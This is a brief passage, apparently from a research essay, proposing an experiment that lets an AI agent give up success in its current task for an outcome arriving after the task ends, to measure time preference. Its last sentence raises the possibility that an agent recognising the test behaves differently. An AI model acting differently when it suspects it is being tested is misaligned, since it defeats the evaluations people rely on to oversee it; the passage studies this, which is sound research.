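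To test time preference, researchers could let an agent give up some success in its current task for an outcome that arrives only after the task ends, and repeat the choice with different delays. This would be more informative than measuring longer tasks or asking models about money, neither of which can settle the dispute. However, an agent that recognised the test might behave differently from one that believed the outcome was real.
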